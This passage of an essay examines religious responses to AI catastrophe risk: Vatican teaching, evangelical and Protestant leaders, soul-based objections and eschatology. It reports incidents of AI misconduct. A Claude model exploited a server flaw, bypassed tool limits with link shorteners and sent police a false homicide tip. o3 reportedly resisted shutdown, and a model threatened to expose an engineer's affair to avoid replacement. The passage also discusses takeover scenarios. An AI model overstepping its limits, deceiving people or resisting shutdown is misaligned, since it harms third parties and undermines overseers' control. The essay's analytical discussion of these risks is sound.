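These statements also differ in authority. As Levin told ChinaTalk, an encyclical carries the weight of Catholic teaching but is not infallible. Leo did not discuss existential risk in his encyclical. He addressed catastrophe most directly in an unscripted answer to a reporter, which is not binding. A Catholic who thinks the warnings are exaggerated therefore disagrees with the pope's opinion but does not contradict a Church teaching about AGI.

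### Whether a consultation has begun

There is no public sign that the Vatican has begun the consultation Levin asked for, but it has created a permanent body that could hold one. The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence first met on 17 June 2026, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026). It brings together four Vatican departments and three pontifical academies, including both academies Levin had in mind. It is meant to coordinate the Holy See's study and use of AI in general.

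The October meeting gave that commission a chance to engage with outside experts, as the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) noted. But the meeting lasted a day and covered AI as a whole. Its co-organiser also campaigns against building superintelligence, and Leo assumed that the guests were uneasy about AI. A consultation to establish how likely AGI is, and how soon it might come, would have to give equal attention to researchers who think the danger is remote.

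It is also unclear whether Levin's network brought about the meeting. Tegmark had been speaking at the Vatican since at least 2024, and he and Russell had helped Benanti write the September 2025 appeal. The industry's warnings in the weeks before the flight from France are a simpler explanation for the reporter's question than a letter delivered ten months earlier.

Leo told the scientists that people already know many of the ethical principles for AI and lack the institutions to apply them, but Levin thinks the Vatican first needs to find out whether a different kind of technology is coming. Leo's approach has the advantage that independent inspectors would be useful even if AGI never arrived. But inspectors need to know what to look for, and checking a hospital's software for bias takes different skills from finding out whether a model is only pretending to obey.

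## Protestant leaders who believe the industry's warnings

Several Protestant leaders accept that AI could escape human control, largely because the people who build it say so. These leaders mostly speak for themselves, since Protestant churches share no central office that could hold a consultation like the one Levin wanted from the Vatican.

### The letter to Trump

On 21 May 2025 two American ministers, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, addressed an open letter, *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), to President Donald Trump. Perrigo, in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, reported for TIME that Rodriguez had spoken at Trump's 2017 inauguration and that Moore, who founded a public relations firm, had served on the evangelical board of his first campaign. The ministers wrote as admirers, calling Trump "the AI President" and saying they believed he led the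 world "by Divine Providence to also guide AI". They invoked providence to give him a responsibility to guide AI, and did not suggest that AI would turn out well without him.

Moore and Rodriguez saw great promise in AI but also "potential peril especially as we approach artificial general intelligence". They wanted America to build AI quickly for medicine and other practical uses, but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They did not explain why such machines would do harm and relied on the industry for that, citing the hundreds of researchers and executives who had signed warnings, "our friend Elon Musk" and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. They wrote that Altman had called it plausible that AI would end the world. Altman had put it more strongly in 2015, when he said that AI "will most likely lead to the end of the world", according to AFP in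 Business Report's *Pope's call to tame AI sets tone for Christian leaders* (2025).

Their main request was for Trump to convene an advisory council, or give the task to an existing body, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. Its members would include believers, ethicists and others without a mainly commercial motive. In The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council*, Moore added that the council should be non-partisan and independent of lobbyists. The two ministers did not ask for licences, compulsory tests or a limit on any system. They wrote of the AI race, "We must win," and wanted AI to accelerate responsibly.

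Moore described himself as "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist". He told AFP that the risk was "way too high to be tolerable", but he feared a repeat of what he called the "paranoid policy" that had held back American nuclear power for 30 years. These views are compatible if the race is for useful tools. A country would not benefit from being the first to build a machine that nobody can control, so it could refuse to build one without necessarily losing the race. But somebody has to judge whether each new system is controllable while under pressure to compete, and an advisory council could not stop a company that judged wrongly.

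According to Perrigo, representatives of the Future of Life Institute gave the letter to journalists. The text is also on one of the institute's websites. This shows that the institute helped publicize the letter, but not that it wrote it. The letter's contrast between tools and uncontrollable machines resembles Max Tegmark's language, but its demand to win the race would be odd coming from a group that campaigns against building superintelligence.

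When the letter was released, The Christian Post counted about a dozen prominent evangelicals among its backers. They included Doug Clay, who heads the Assemblies of God, a Pentecostal denomination, and Tim Clinton, president of the American Association of Christian Counselors. The online list names 32 people. Five of them, including Rodriguez, hold posts in his National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference. Others are private individuals, such as a retired Church of England vicar and a man who describes himself only as "Christian and father". The list is evidence of what some well-connected leaders think, but weak evidence of what evangelicals in general think.

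In September 2026, AI executives were asking for guardrails, and Trump replied that the only one AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Munroe (2026) quotes the reply with horror in *Hey, Evangelicals, You Did This!*. Moore and Rodriguez had also told Trump that the matter depended on him, but they wanted him to take advice.

### Believing people one dislikes

That same month the Baptist theologian Russell Moore (2026), in *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, asked readers of the evangelical magazine Christianity Today why no one cares that the heads of the most influential AI companies agree their systems are "almost beyond human control". His title makes a fair point, since an unpleasant man can tell the truth. To carry much weight, though, the point needs more premises than the title supplies. One way to fill it out, as an argument from testimony,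 is this:

1. The people who run the leading AI companies say that their systems are close to escaping control.
2. They know those systems better than outsiders do.
3. They have little to gain from saying this if it is false.
4. Their saying it therefore makes it more likely to be true.
5. If it is true, the harm could be so great that even a moderate probability calls for action.

Evangelicals Now reported that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had all endorsed the slowdown proposed by their rival Dario Amodei. CBN News' *'Gambling with Our Lives'* (2026) told the Christian broadcaster's audience that AI executives all agreed the technology was developing dangerously fast.

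Some of their staff went further. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, posted a widely shared warning in September. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" The writer Andrew Doyle quotes this reply and attributes to Hubinger the estimate of more than 10% within a decade that Evangelicals Now reported without naming him. Doyle also says Hubinger saw no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

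Jeff Munroe, who edits the Reformed Journal, told his readers that the leaders of the AI companies gave a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade. He seems to have combined two people's statements. Hubinger, who does not lead a company, gave the 10% figure, but he was speaking of ten years, not four. Coxon mentioned the end of the decade in a Fox News interview that The Daily Wire described, but he was saying when self-improving systems could become capable of taking over the world. Mistakes like this do real damage because readers who cannot check the technical argument have to rely on what these people said.

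The premise that executives have little to gain is the most doubtful. A warning can work as an advertisement, because a product that might take over the world sounds worth buying. Large companies may also welcome rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. An essay from Religion News Service points out that fear of extinction seems to persuade AI's boosters to put more money and effort into making sure that AGI turns out well, rather than deterring them. But a company that calls its own product deadly invites regulation and lawsuits and may frighten its customers.

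How much the motive matters depends on how often executives would give such warnings if there were no danger. Suppose that a reader starts with a 5% belief that the danger is real. Suppose also that executives would give the warning with a probability of 80% if it were real and 40% if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the reader's belief should rise to

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.4) ≈ 9.5%.

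If the executives would be equally likely to give the warning whether or not it was true, the reader should keep their estimate at 5%. These figures are only illustrative. Cynics tend to miss that a selfish motive can make testimony worthless without making the claim any less likely than it was before. Four executives also don't count as four independent witnesses, because they sell similar products and depend on the same investors.

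The last premise therefore matters more than the executives' honesty. Someone who thought there was a 5% chance of losing control of AI would have good reason to act even if no executive had ever warned about it.

Russell Moore's complaint that no one cares was already becoming less true when he made it. Fortune (2026) compared Coxon's post with earlier departures to explain why it spread. When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, there was barely any public opposition to data centres, and much of the public saw the company's troubles as an internal corporate story. By September 2026, a survey found that 64% of respondents opposed building data centres rapidly and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. People who already resented the industry may have been more willing to listen to warnings that it was dangerous. That would help explain the attention the post received,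 but it isn't evidence that Coxon was right.

### Merrifield's suspicion

Gavin Merrifield of Christians in Science distrusts companies that turned cautious when their finances looked shaky, in effect rejecting the premise that they have little to gain from caution. His case could be stronger than he made it. A company whose growth is faltering would rather tell investors that it slowed down for humanity's sake than that it failed to attract customers. An industry-wide slowdown would also benefit the leading companies by preserving their lead. And the executives already knew about the danger. Altman talked about the end of the world in 2015 and then spent a decade building the technology.

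Amodei can answer that the timing reflects that summer's faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face. A warning in September fits both explanations, so the date does not show which is right. But Merrifield's explanation does not account for the older warnings. *Hopes and Hazards of Artificial Intelligence* (Molhoek and Peters, 2024) cites the 2023 statement in which some 350 technologists ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2026 the companies added a request to go more slowly, and Merrifield's suspicion applies more to that remedy than to the danger.

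Merrifield criticizes the latecomers by pointing out that outsiders urged caution years earlier. Those outsiders are also better witnesses than the executives, since most of them have no shares to protect. Anyone who rejects the executives' testimony still has to consider these earlier warnings.

David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister at Durham University, told Evangelicals Now that AI is surrounded by hype, both from companies that want money to build a utopia and from media and politicians who fear Armageddon. He concluded that "we need to tread carefully". The Daily Wire, a conservative American site, is also suspicious of former employees. It says only a few people win from AI "hysteria", and treats Coxon's interview as a pitch for regulation. But Coxon would also want regulation if he sincerely believed what he says, so his support for it is not evidence for or against his honesty.

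Better evidence would be something that honest and self-interested speakers are likely to do differently:

| Evidence | If the warning is honest | If it is self-interested |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | The company accepts rules that cost it money or its lead | It favours rules that fall mainly on competitors |
| Private records | Internal messages show the same fear before the financial trouble | The fear appears mainly in public statements |
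| Persistence | Executives keep warning after share prices recover | They lose interest |
| Former staff | People who have given up their shares repeat the warning | They report that managers exaggerated |
| Access | Outsiders may test the systems and publish what they find | The public has to take the company's word |

None of these is conclusive. A company could believe its own warnings and still lobby for convenient rules, and former staff may have grudges or want attention. To his credit, Amodei includes outside evaluators and limits on speed in his plan, but it is easy to propose limits that a company does not yet have to obey.

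Outside access is the most useful because it lets independent researchers test the systems themselves. If they find that AI agents evade their overseers, nobody needs to decide whether Amodei is sincere. His sincerity should not count for much either if they look hard and find nothing, although a capable system might hide what it can do.

Merrifield advises people to ask of any new technology "who it benefits most and how". The same question is worth asking about a slowdown. People who trust the executives and people who think the executives are protecting their shares can both support independent inspection, but they will disagree about how many of the rules the companies should write.

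### Ted Peters and human sin

Ted Peters, a Lutheran theologian and emeritus professor at the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley, signed the letter to Trump. In Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* (2025), he warns that superintelligence could make the human race extinct and that bad actors could use AI to dominate the world. Peters gives no probability, but he goes further than John Wyatt, who finds the talk of extinction overblown.

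Peters considered the letter "fairly well-worded", but he mistakenly took it to ask for government guardrails that would stop development before "an AI Frankenstein monster" got loose. Moore and Rodriguez opposed building uncontrollable machines, but they asked for advice and said they did not want AI to slow down. Peters was also uneasy about their emphasis on American leadership, which he thought was at least patriotic and at most nationalist. He supposed they might hope a dominant America would protect the planet.

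He too relies heavily on the industry. In a research brief for the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences, he and Braden Molhoek ask why technology leaders fear a takeover by superintelligence, and answer mostly by quoting open letters in which those leaders express the fear. This shows that the leaders are afraid, but it explains very little about how a takeover would happen.

Molhoek and Peters are more helpful on what would follow if alignment succeeded. A perfectly aligned system would do what its controllers intended, and Christians believe that those controllers are sinners. "Technological progress never guarantees moral progress," they write. They suggest that the police could restrain criminals who use AI only if the police had more powerful AI, and ask how anyone would arrange that. Solving alignment could thus reduce the risk that a runaway machine causes extinction while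 increasing the risk that whoever owns an obedient one dominates everyone else. Atheists can see this too, but Christians who take sin seriously have a particular reason to stay worried after engineers announce that they have control.

Peters is less convincing about machine selfhood. In November 2025 he wrote that no monster had appeared, but that there was a "first sign of an emergent AI self or ego". He was referring to a report that OpenAI's o3 model had refused to shut down in research by Palisade, a non-profit laboratory. According to the revised brief of June 2025, AI showed neither intentions of its own nor self-awareness. The refusal is not good evidence that this had changed. Training may have taught the model to finish its tasks, which it could not do after a shutdown. People could lose control of such a system even if it had no ego, so Peters could drop the claim about an ego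 and keep his warning.

### An Adventist article on autonomy

*God, Humanity and AI* (Jones, 2025) reached Seventh-day Adventist readers through Liberty magazine and then a church website. William Jones leads the Future of Life Institute's religions initiative, which helps religious groups express their own concerns about AI (Future of Life Institute, *William Jones*). The article is therefore evidence that Adventist editors found the argument worth printing, but it does not show an official Adventist position or an independent Adventist judgement.

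Jones's view of AI executives is similar to the one in Russell Moore's title. He thinks they have "some strange ideas", but he takes their warnings, including Altman's remark that AI could mean "lights out for all of us", as evidence.

He defines AGI as AI that equals or outperforms people in intelligence, generality and autonomy, meaning the ability to act on its own. The usual definition covers only the first two. Autonomy, like access to computers and money, gives a system more ways to resist its overseers. Including it in the definition also helps clarify the distinction Moore and Rodriguez drew between powerful tools and autonomous machines. For example, a government could let a company build a system that designs drugs but forbid the company to let it run laboratories and spend money unsupervised.

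Jones then claims that superhuman autonomous systems would be "by nature, uncontrollable", citing only a news report about OpenAI's turn towards superintelligence. If he is right, alignment research on such systems is hopeless and the only safe course is not to build them. But a system able to resist correction might still accept it, and much of alignment research aims to build one that does. Nobody has shown that researchers can do this, which is reason enough for caution even if such systems are not uncontrollable by nature.

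Restricting autonomy would be difficult in practice because companies already sell it. The systems that attacked Hugging Face were agents, and customers want agents because they can work unattended. Anyone writing a rule against autonomy would have to decide how much to allow.

Jones also connects the danger to religious freedom. He asks how communities with different beliefs could live together among AI systems with superhuman powers of manipulation, whether "an atheistic elite" controlled them or nobody did. He expects future systems to lead people astray in ways that look less like the golden calf and more like "the figures of apocalyptic prophecy". Jones intends this as a comparison, but some preachers make the connection to prophecy literally.

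### Preaching from Revelation

*AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, describes a Sunday sermon by Joseph Hutchinson, the 74-year-old pastor of Gospel Light Baptist Church in Orangeburg, South Carolina. Hutchinson began with the Book of Revelation and explained how AI would fit into the end times. "AI wants to be God," he warned. Questions from his congregation of about 150 had prompted the sermon. He told Higgins that in roughly 50 years of preaching he had never heard so much anxiety about anything, including wars and the economy.

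Hutchinson said that the more people predict doom, the more his listeners conclude that "the preacher must have been right, and the Bible must be right". In the argument from testimony, expert warnings are evidence that AI is dangerous, but in his account listeners take them as confirmation of the Bible, which had already foretold the trouble. These listeners could be very alarmed without having heard of AI alignment.

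If engineers demonstrated a reliable way to switch off any AI system, someone who feared loss of control should worry much less. This might not reassure someone who feared that people would worship AI, or that it would serve the Antichrist, since people can worship a machine that its owners firmly control.

Belief in prophecy does not lead everyone to the same policy either. Peters describes Peter Thiel, the billionaire co-founder of PayPal and Palantir, as a "Christian apocalypticist" who recognises the dangers and fears helping the Antichrist, yet favours rapid technological advance. Thiel and Hutchinson both take the end times seriously, but that belief alone does not predict a person's position on a slowdown.

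Hutchinson leads one small church, and no survey shows how many American congregations share its reasons. Higgins presents preaching about AI as a new political risk for the companies, because churches are good at helping people speak up for their communities. Campaigners for a slowdown may welcome the support, but they should ask what a congregation fears before assuming it wants inspectors in AI laboratories.

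## Whether a machine without a soul can be dangerous

Joseph Hutchinson's congregation did not need a theory of machine minds to be afraid of AI. Some other believers are calm about AI because they already have such a theory. They hold that only human beings have a rational soul, and they infer that a computer could never get the better of us. Few of them spell the inference out. In full it would run:

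1. No machine has a rational soul.
2. Only a being with a rational soul can do what a takeover requires.
3. Therefore no machine can take over.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. Some people doubt that machines lack an inner life. A writer for Santa Clara University's ethics centre notes that critics faulted Pope Leo's encyclical for not engaging with arguments that AI models may be or become conscious. But most religious people who fear AI agree with Leo that machines lack an inner life, so they must instead reject the premise that a takeover requires a rational soul.

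### What human uniqueness leaves open

The doctrine of human uniqueness concerns who has a rational soul and leaves open what a machine without one can do. A Catholic may believe that God creates every human soul directly and gives none to machines, and still think that a machine could find a flaw in a bank's software or plan a campaign better than a general. Believing that only humans pray does not imply that only humans can play chess, and the Church did not have to revise any teaching when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997.

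Much of the argument's appeal comes from verbs with two meanings. To deceive someone, in the full sense, is to know the truth and intend the other person to believe something else. Bengio and colleagues use the word only for a system's observable outputs and their effects. If the argument is about deceiving, planning and seizing power in the full sense, most Catholics should grant that machines can do none of these. But then it proves only that no machine can take over knowingly and on purpose, as a human usurper would. People might still lose control. If the argument is about effects, its conclusion would be reassuring, but the premise that machines lack these abilities is then a prediction about how they will perform, and theology offers no way to check it.

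The two meanings are easy to confuse. A Christianity.com article, *Superintelligence May Be Smart, but it Will Never Be Divine*, argues that the fear of the Lord is the beginning of knowledge, so Christians "will always have a leg up on any superintelligence". The advantage it describes is in recognising God's presence and activity in the world. That may be the most important knowledge there is, but it would not help anyone regain access to a computer system that had locked them out.

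The best case for the premise about ability comes from Aquinas. He held that to understand is to grasp what many things have in common, such as what makes every triangle a triangle, and that no bodily organ can do this. Someone could conclude that a machine cannot do any task that depends on abstract thought. But Aquinas also thought that clever behaviour can occur without reasoning. In the *Summa Theologiae* he considers a hound that tracks a stag to a place where three roads meet, finds no scent on two of them and runs down the third without sniffing, as though it had reasoned by elimination. He denies that the hound reasons or chooses, and says that God gave it an orderly inclination, much as a clockmaker arranges the parts of a clock. Tracking a stag is far less demanding than seizing power, but Aquinas evidently accepted that a creature without a rational soul can reach the answer that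 reasoning would have reached.

### Ability without thought

The clearest official statement of this distinction is the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), written jointly by its offices for doctrine and culture and approved by Pope Francis. It says AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think". A footnote adds that even a future AGI that appeared truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature". This claim is about what kind of thing the machine is, so no performance test could refute it.

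They insist on this doctrine because they fear that people who equate intelligence with performing tasks will start to value one another by the work each can do, and that the unborn, the unconscious and the old will then count for less. The doctrine is meant to protect the weak and has little to do with forecasting, so a Catholic who used it to estimate how capable machines are would be putting it to a different use.

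The Vatican also takes the danger from AI seriously, up to a point. In a passage on warfare, the two offices write that it is a small step from machines that can kill precisely on their own to machines capable of large-scale destruction. They report that some AI researchers see an "existential risk" to whole regions or even to humanity, and write that this danger "demands serious attention." In the next paragraph, however, they call the risks "theoretical" and say that misuse by malicious people is the more immediate and pressing concern. They come closer to the loss-of-control argument in a passage on responsibility, where they write that as AI models become better at learning independently, people's ability to keep control of them "may effectively diminish".

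The two offices do not fully separate ability from thought. They also write that AI's logical and mathematical framework imposes "inherent limitations", and that human thought is a creative process that "eludes programming". A reader looking for the premise about ability could find part of it there. But their examples of what a machine working only with data will miss are what people learn from an illness, an embrace of reconciliation and a sunset, and an AI system could take over a computer network without learning any of these things.

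They also deny machines a conscience, which should make a believer more worried. If only a human being can hear the voice of conscience, then a very capable machine has no such voice to tell it to stop when a task leads towards harm. Engineers may be able to train a machine to behave as if it had a conscience. Much of alignment researchers' work is trying to find out whether that imitation would hold up under pressure.

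### A tool that slips out of control

Other religious thinkers start from the idea that AI is a tool. Noreen Herzfeld, who teaches science and religion in Minnesota and has degrees in computer science and theology, took this approach in a Council on Foreign Relations webinar, *AI’s Religious and Policy Implications*. She said that all tools amplify something of their users, and that because people are sinners, AI will amplify their untruths and anger along with their intelligence and care. She worries about giving the tool "its own agency", especially in war. Machines could speed up the fighting until people no longer had time to take part in decisions, and nobody would be accountable for what happened because a machine cannot be held accountable.

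Herzfeld described a dispute about whether autonomous weapons would make war more just, in which both sides assume that machines have no feelings. Ron Arkin of Georgia Tech believes that these weapons would fight more justly than soldiers because they would never target anyone out of anger or revenge. Robert Latiff, a retired general, expects them to make war less just, so the assumption that machines have no inner life does not settle whether they are dangerous.

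Calling AI a tool keeps the blame on people, which is why Leo insists on it too. But the word can wrongly suggest that a bad owner is the only danger, since most tools stay where their owner puts them. *Antiqua et Nova* encourages this view when it turns from existential risk to malicious users on the ground that AI, like any tool, is "an extension of human power". People do lose control of soulless things, such as a fire or a lorry with failed brakes. Anyone who calls AI a tool has to add that, unlike these, an AI agent can search for ways round a user who tries to block it.

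Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian at Villanova University who spoke at the same webinar, also said that development needs to slow down, although her view of technology is very different from Herzfeld's. She objected to treating technology as "an object or a tool for our use". She regards it as an extension of biological life and thinks that human beings are still evolving.

### The short answer from Christians for Impact

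In a few lines on the soul, Christians for Impact calls the objection "mostly irrelevant" because the risks it lists do not depend on whether an AI system has a soul or any experiences. The objection would matter if a machine needed a soul, or consciousness, to have the abilities that make it dangerous. The group calls that claim controversial and says it does not seem to follow directly from Christian theology.

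It then argues from the believer's own premise. If today's AI systems have no souls, then holding conversations, writing computer programs and poems, and answering doctoral-level science questions do not require a soul, since these systems do all of those things. The more firmly someone denies that machines have souls, the more each new machine achievement counts against the premise about ability. Materialists cannot use this argument, since they do not think people have souls either.

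A defender of the premise can always point to another thing machines have not yet done. This is legitimate, but it is reassuring only if the defender can identify in advance an ability that a takeover requires and that no machine will acquire. Otherwise the defender will learn that a supposed limit was wrong only after a machine has passed it. Christians for Impact also points out that some of the risks do not require human-level general intelligence, because a system could be superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in others.

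This answer relies on the least theology, but it doesn't explain what a machine is doing when it appears to plan. *Antiqua et Nova* addresses that question, and Herzfeld is more useful on who is to blame. A believer can accept all of these answers together.

### Watts on materialism and electricity

David Watts, a biophysicist, told Evangelicals Now that materialism lies behind the belief in inevitable superintelligence. His case is better than the argument from the soul alone. He did not elaborate, but he presumably meant that materialists see the brain as a machine made of flesh. To them, brains prove that matter can think, so engineers should eventually be able to build something that thinks better.

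Someone who believes that human thought depends on an immaterial soul won't accept the brain as proof that matter alone can produce intelligence. Watts is right that such a person loses one of the usual reasons for expecting superintelligence. But that loss doesn't give them a reason to reject the idea. The record of what machines have done is another reason to expect superintelligence, and a Christian can examine it as well as anyone. Watts's argument is also narrower than it looks, because it is aimed at the claim that superintelligence is inevitable. People who campaign against superintelligence reject that claim too, or they would have no reason to campaign.

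His second point is that superintelligence could replace humanity completely "only by means of robotic machines", and that robots and computers run on electricity. People can live without it, as they did for millennia, though he grants that losing it would significantly affect the way people live now.

This objection has some force against the claim that AI could cause extinction. A system that killed everyone before it had robots to run the power stations would soon lose power, so a system that planned ahead would have a reason not to. People would also know to cut off its power. But the world had only about a billion people in 1800, when it managed without electricity. It now has about eight billion, who depend on electricity for much of their water, food and medicine. Cutting off a whole country's supply to stop an AI system would itself be a catastrophe. Somebody would have to order it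 early, while the evidence was still ambiguous, and if copies of the system were running in several countries, they would all have to act.

A system that needed people to run the power stations might keep them working under its direction. That would be the outcome Paul Christiano described, in which humanity survives without governing itself. Watts was talking about the complete replacement of humanity, so he could accept this. His argument gives much more reason to doubt that AI would cause extinction than to doubt that it would take over.

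### The intellect and the Riemann hypothesis

In Catholic teaching the soul has two powers, intellect and will, so a believer might think that a machine without a soul lacks the intellect or the will that a takeover requires. Evidence from the autumn of 2026 bears on both claims.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Volunteers confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the Riemann hypothesis, then ran the proof through several independent checking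 programs. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes his own check with a separately written program, which went through nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems and found no errors.

Pure mathematics is about as close as any human work comes to what Aquinas meant by understanding, because its objects are not material. It looked like a strong candidate for a task that only a rational soul could do, if such a task exists. A sceptic cannot attribute a machine's formally checked proof to fluent imitation, because the checking program accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules, regardless of how persuasive the proof sounds.

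A sceptic can fairly object that Alpöge has a soul and took part, so the proof does not show what Claude could have done alone. But if the premise about ability applies only to machines working without human help, it gives little reason to think machines are safe, because a machine could also have help in a takeover from people who were malicious, deceived or unaware of what they were helping with.

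The proof also illustrates the Vatican's distinction unusually well, because for a time mathematicians knew that it was correct while they were still working out why. By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page draft, written with the help of three AI systems, that tried to explain the argument for the hypothesis in the style of ordinary mathematics. The draft reduced the central inequality to thirteen further statements but proved none of them outright. A Catholic can reasonably say that Claude helped to produce a proof that it did not understand, and that hardly anyone else understood at first.

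Mathematicians could trust a proof they did not yet understand because they had a reliable way to check it, but nobody has a program that can check in the same way whether an AI system's plan for running a power grid is safe. Mathematics also suits a machine because the goal is precise and there are no opponents. The proof shows that an intellect without a soul can do more than many people supposed, but it doesn't show that a machine could outmanoeuvre people trying to stop it.

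### The will and a false murder tip

*Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document, states that AI systems pursue goals that people have assigned to them. A system can do harm while pursuing such a goal, even if it has no desires of its own. This partly answers the other, more intuitive form of the premise, that a machine wants nothing and so has no reason to take over.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases of this kind on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that was meant to require a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found did very little harm.

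Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page had a police tip form for an unsolved homicide. The instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and sent the message, although the page contained no description. The Philadelphia police said that the tip, dated 18 July, was flagged as spam and that nobody passed it on for investigation. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

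An engineer might explain the incident this way. The model's goal was to complete a plausible task on whatever page it reached, so when it reached a tip form, it wrote the kind of tip that people submit. The people who wrote the instructions had listed the harmful actions they could think of and missed one. The goal they gave the model differed from the one they had in mind, which is how alignment ordinarily fails.

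A Catholic who follows *Antiqua et Nova* would say instead that nobody bore false witness, because the model is not a person and cannot sin. It had no memory of the event and no knowledge of the truth to betray. Yet a false statement about a killing reached the police, and if they had believed it, an innocent person might have come under suspicion. The Vatican holds that people who use AI to accomplish a task are ultimately responsible for "the power they have delegated", and here Anthropic's staff had delegated the power to send messages to strangers.

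Both accounts lead to the same safeguard: the software should stop the model from submitting anything to a live website until a person has read and approved it. The engineer wants this because no list of forbidden actions will be complete, and the Catholic because only a person can answer for a statement to the police. Anthropic went further and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. The safeguard should be the same whether or not Claude "lied". The engineer may describe any later training as making the model honest, and the Catholic may describe it as making the model produce fewer falsehoods, but they would be talking about the same training.

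A spam filter stopped the false tip, so the incident is poor evidence about takeovers, but it does show that a machine can do something harmful that nobody chose. The link-shortening cases are closer to loss of control. Anthropic calls the pattern behind most of the incidents "persistence", meaning that when the model could not finish a task within its limits, it worked around them instead of stopping. A person who tries to switch a system off is also an obstacle to its task, so a much more capable system with the same habit could resist its overseers without hating them or wanting power for its own sake. In September Anthropic said that in its more serious cybersecurity incidents, too, the models had never strayed from trying to solve the exercises it gave them.

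### A Buddhist teacher with nothing to reconcile

Soryu Forall, a Zen monk, fears AI and does not have to reconcile that fear with a doctrine of human uniqueness. He founded and leads the Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth, in Vermont. In *Buddhism, Monasteries and Existential Threats with Soryu Forall*, Simonsen introduces him as a teacher whose ethics begins with protecting life on Earth from destruction. In an interview for The Soul of AI's *Cyborgregores & Artificial Wisdom*, Forall talked about people who feel driven to create a superintelligent machine, almost a god, whatever the consequences, and about the existential risks they are taking.

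Buddhists do not believe in a creator who made human beings in his image, and Buddhist teaching generally denies that anyone has a permanent soul. On this view, the premise that a machine would need a soul to have dangerous abilities is false, because people have conquered continents without one. Many Buddhists consider a human birth a rare and precious chance for enlightenment, but that is no reason to think machines harmless.

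Forall speaks for his own community, not for Buddhism. According to Simonsen, he wants his students to develop the wisdom, compassion and power to create AI systems that "genuinely care for all life". The Vatican, however, holds that no AI application can genuinely experience empathy. Someone who believed that a machine cared might trust it with more power than someone who thought it only imitated care. Neither could observe the caring itself, so both would have to test how the system behaves when it has an opportunity to do harm. Their disagreement about whether it cares would matter only after it passed those tests.

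## Whether God would allow humanity to die out

A Christian can accept that a machine without a soul might outwit everyone on earth and still expect God to intervene before it killed them all. This expectation comes from eschatology, the teaching about how history ends. Christians believe it ends with the return of Christ, and many infer that nothing can wipe out humanity before then.

### The case from Christ's return

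The inference has two premises:

1. When Christ returns, some people will still be alive.
2. If humanity had already died out, nobody would be.

It follows that humanity will not die out before Christ returns. Only the premise about survivors is open to dispute, and it has strong support. Part of that support is the creed's line about Christ judging "the living and the dead". Catholics also expect events before his return that require people to be alive. According to the Catechism on the Vatican's website, the Jewish people will accept Christ, and the Church will pass through "a final trial that will shake the faith of many believers".

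Reedy (2023) claimed in *Christianity Versus Effective Altruism*, an article for the American Christian blog Juicy Ecumenism, that the Bible "rejects the premise of existential risk". He was answering 80,000 Hours, a secular careers service, which holds that "our first priority should be to survive". Reedy argued that in scripture, the possibility that people will ultimately destroy themselves is not a concern, because God will bring this world to an end.

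In *Is AI the end of the world?*, written for the British Christian charity CARE, Dan Wells reaches a similar conclusion but spends more time on the danger. He describes a test in which an AI model threatened to expose an engineer's fictional affair after learning that the engineer planned to replace it. But he is sure that the end of the world is in Christ's hands, and so will not come "through the medium of AI".

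After Pope Leo's encyclical came out, an online commenter attributed the same belief to Catholics, saying they hold that mankind cannot destroy itself because it has to last until the Second Coming. The commenter used this belief against the AI companies. Some people who want AGI quickly argue that humanity will destroy itself without it, but that reason for haste disappears if humanity cannot destroy itself.

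### What the texts imply

These writers, and a former Catholic who debated Peter Wygnański online, cite texts that differ greatly in how much they prove:

| Text | Who cites it | What follows about survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Peter 3:7: God keeps the earth for fire until the day of judgment | Reedy | The earth lasts until then, with or without people |
| Ephesians 1:20–21: Christ is above every power | Dan Wells | Christ could stop a catastrophe, but might not |
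| 1 Corinthians 15:24–25: the end comes when Christ has destroyed every rival authority | Dan Wells | God decides when the end comes, by unstated means |
| Luke 21:27: people will see the Son of Man coming | Dan Wells | Some people are probably alive |
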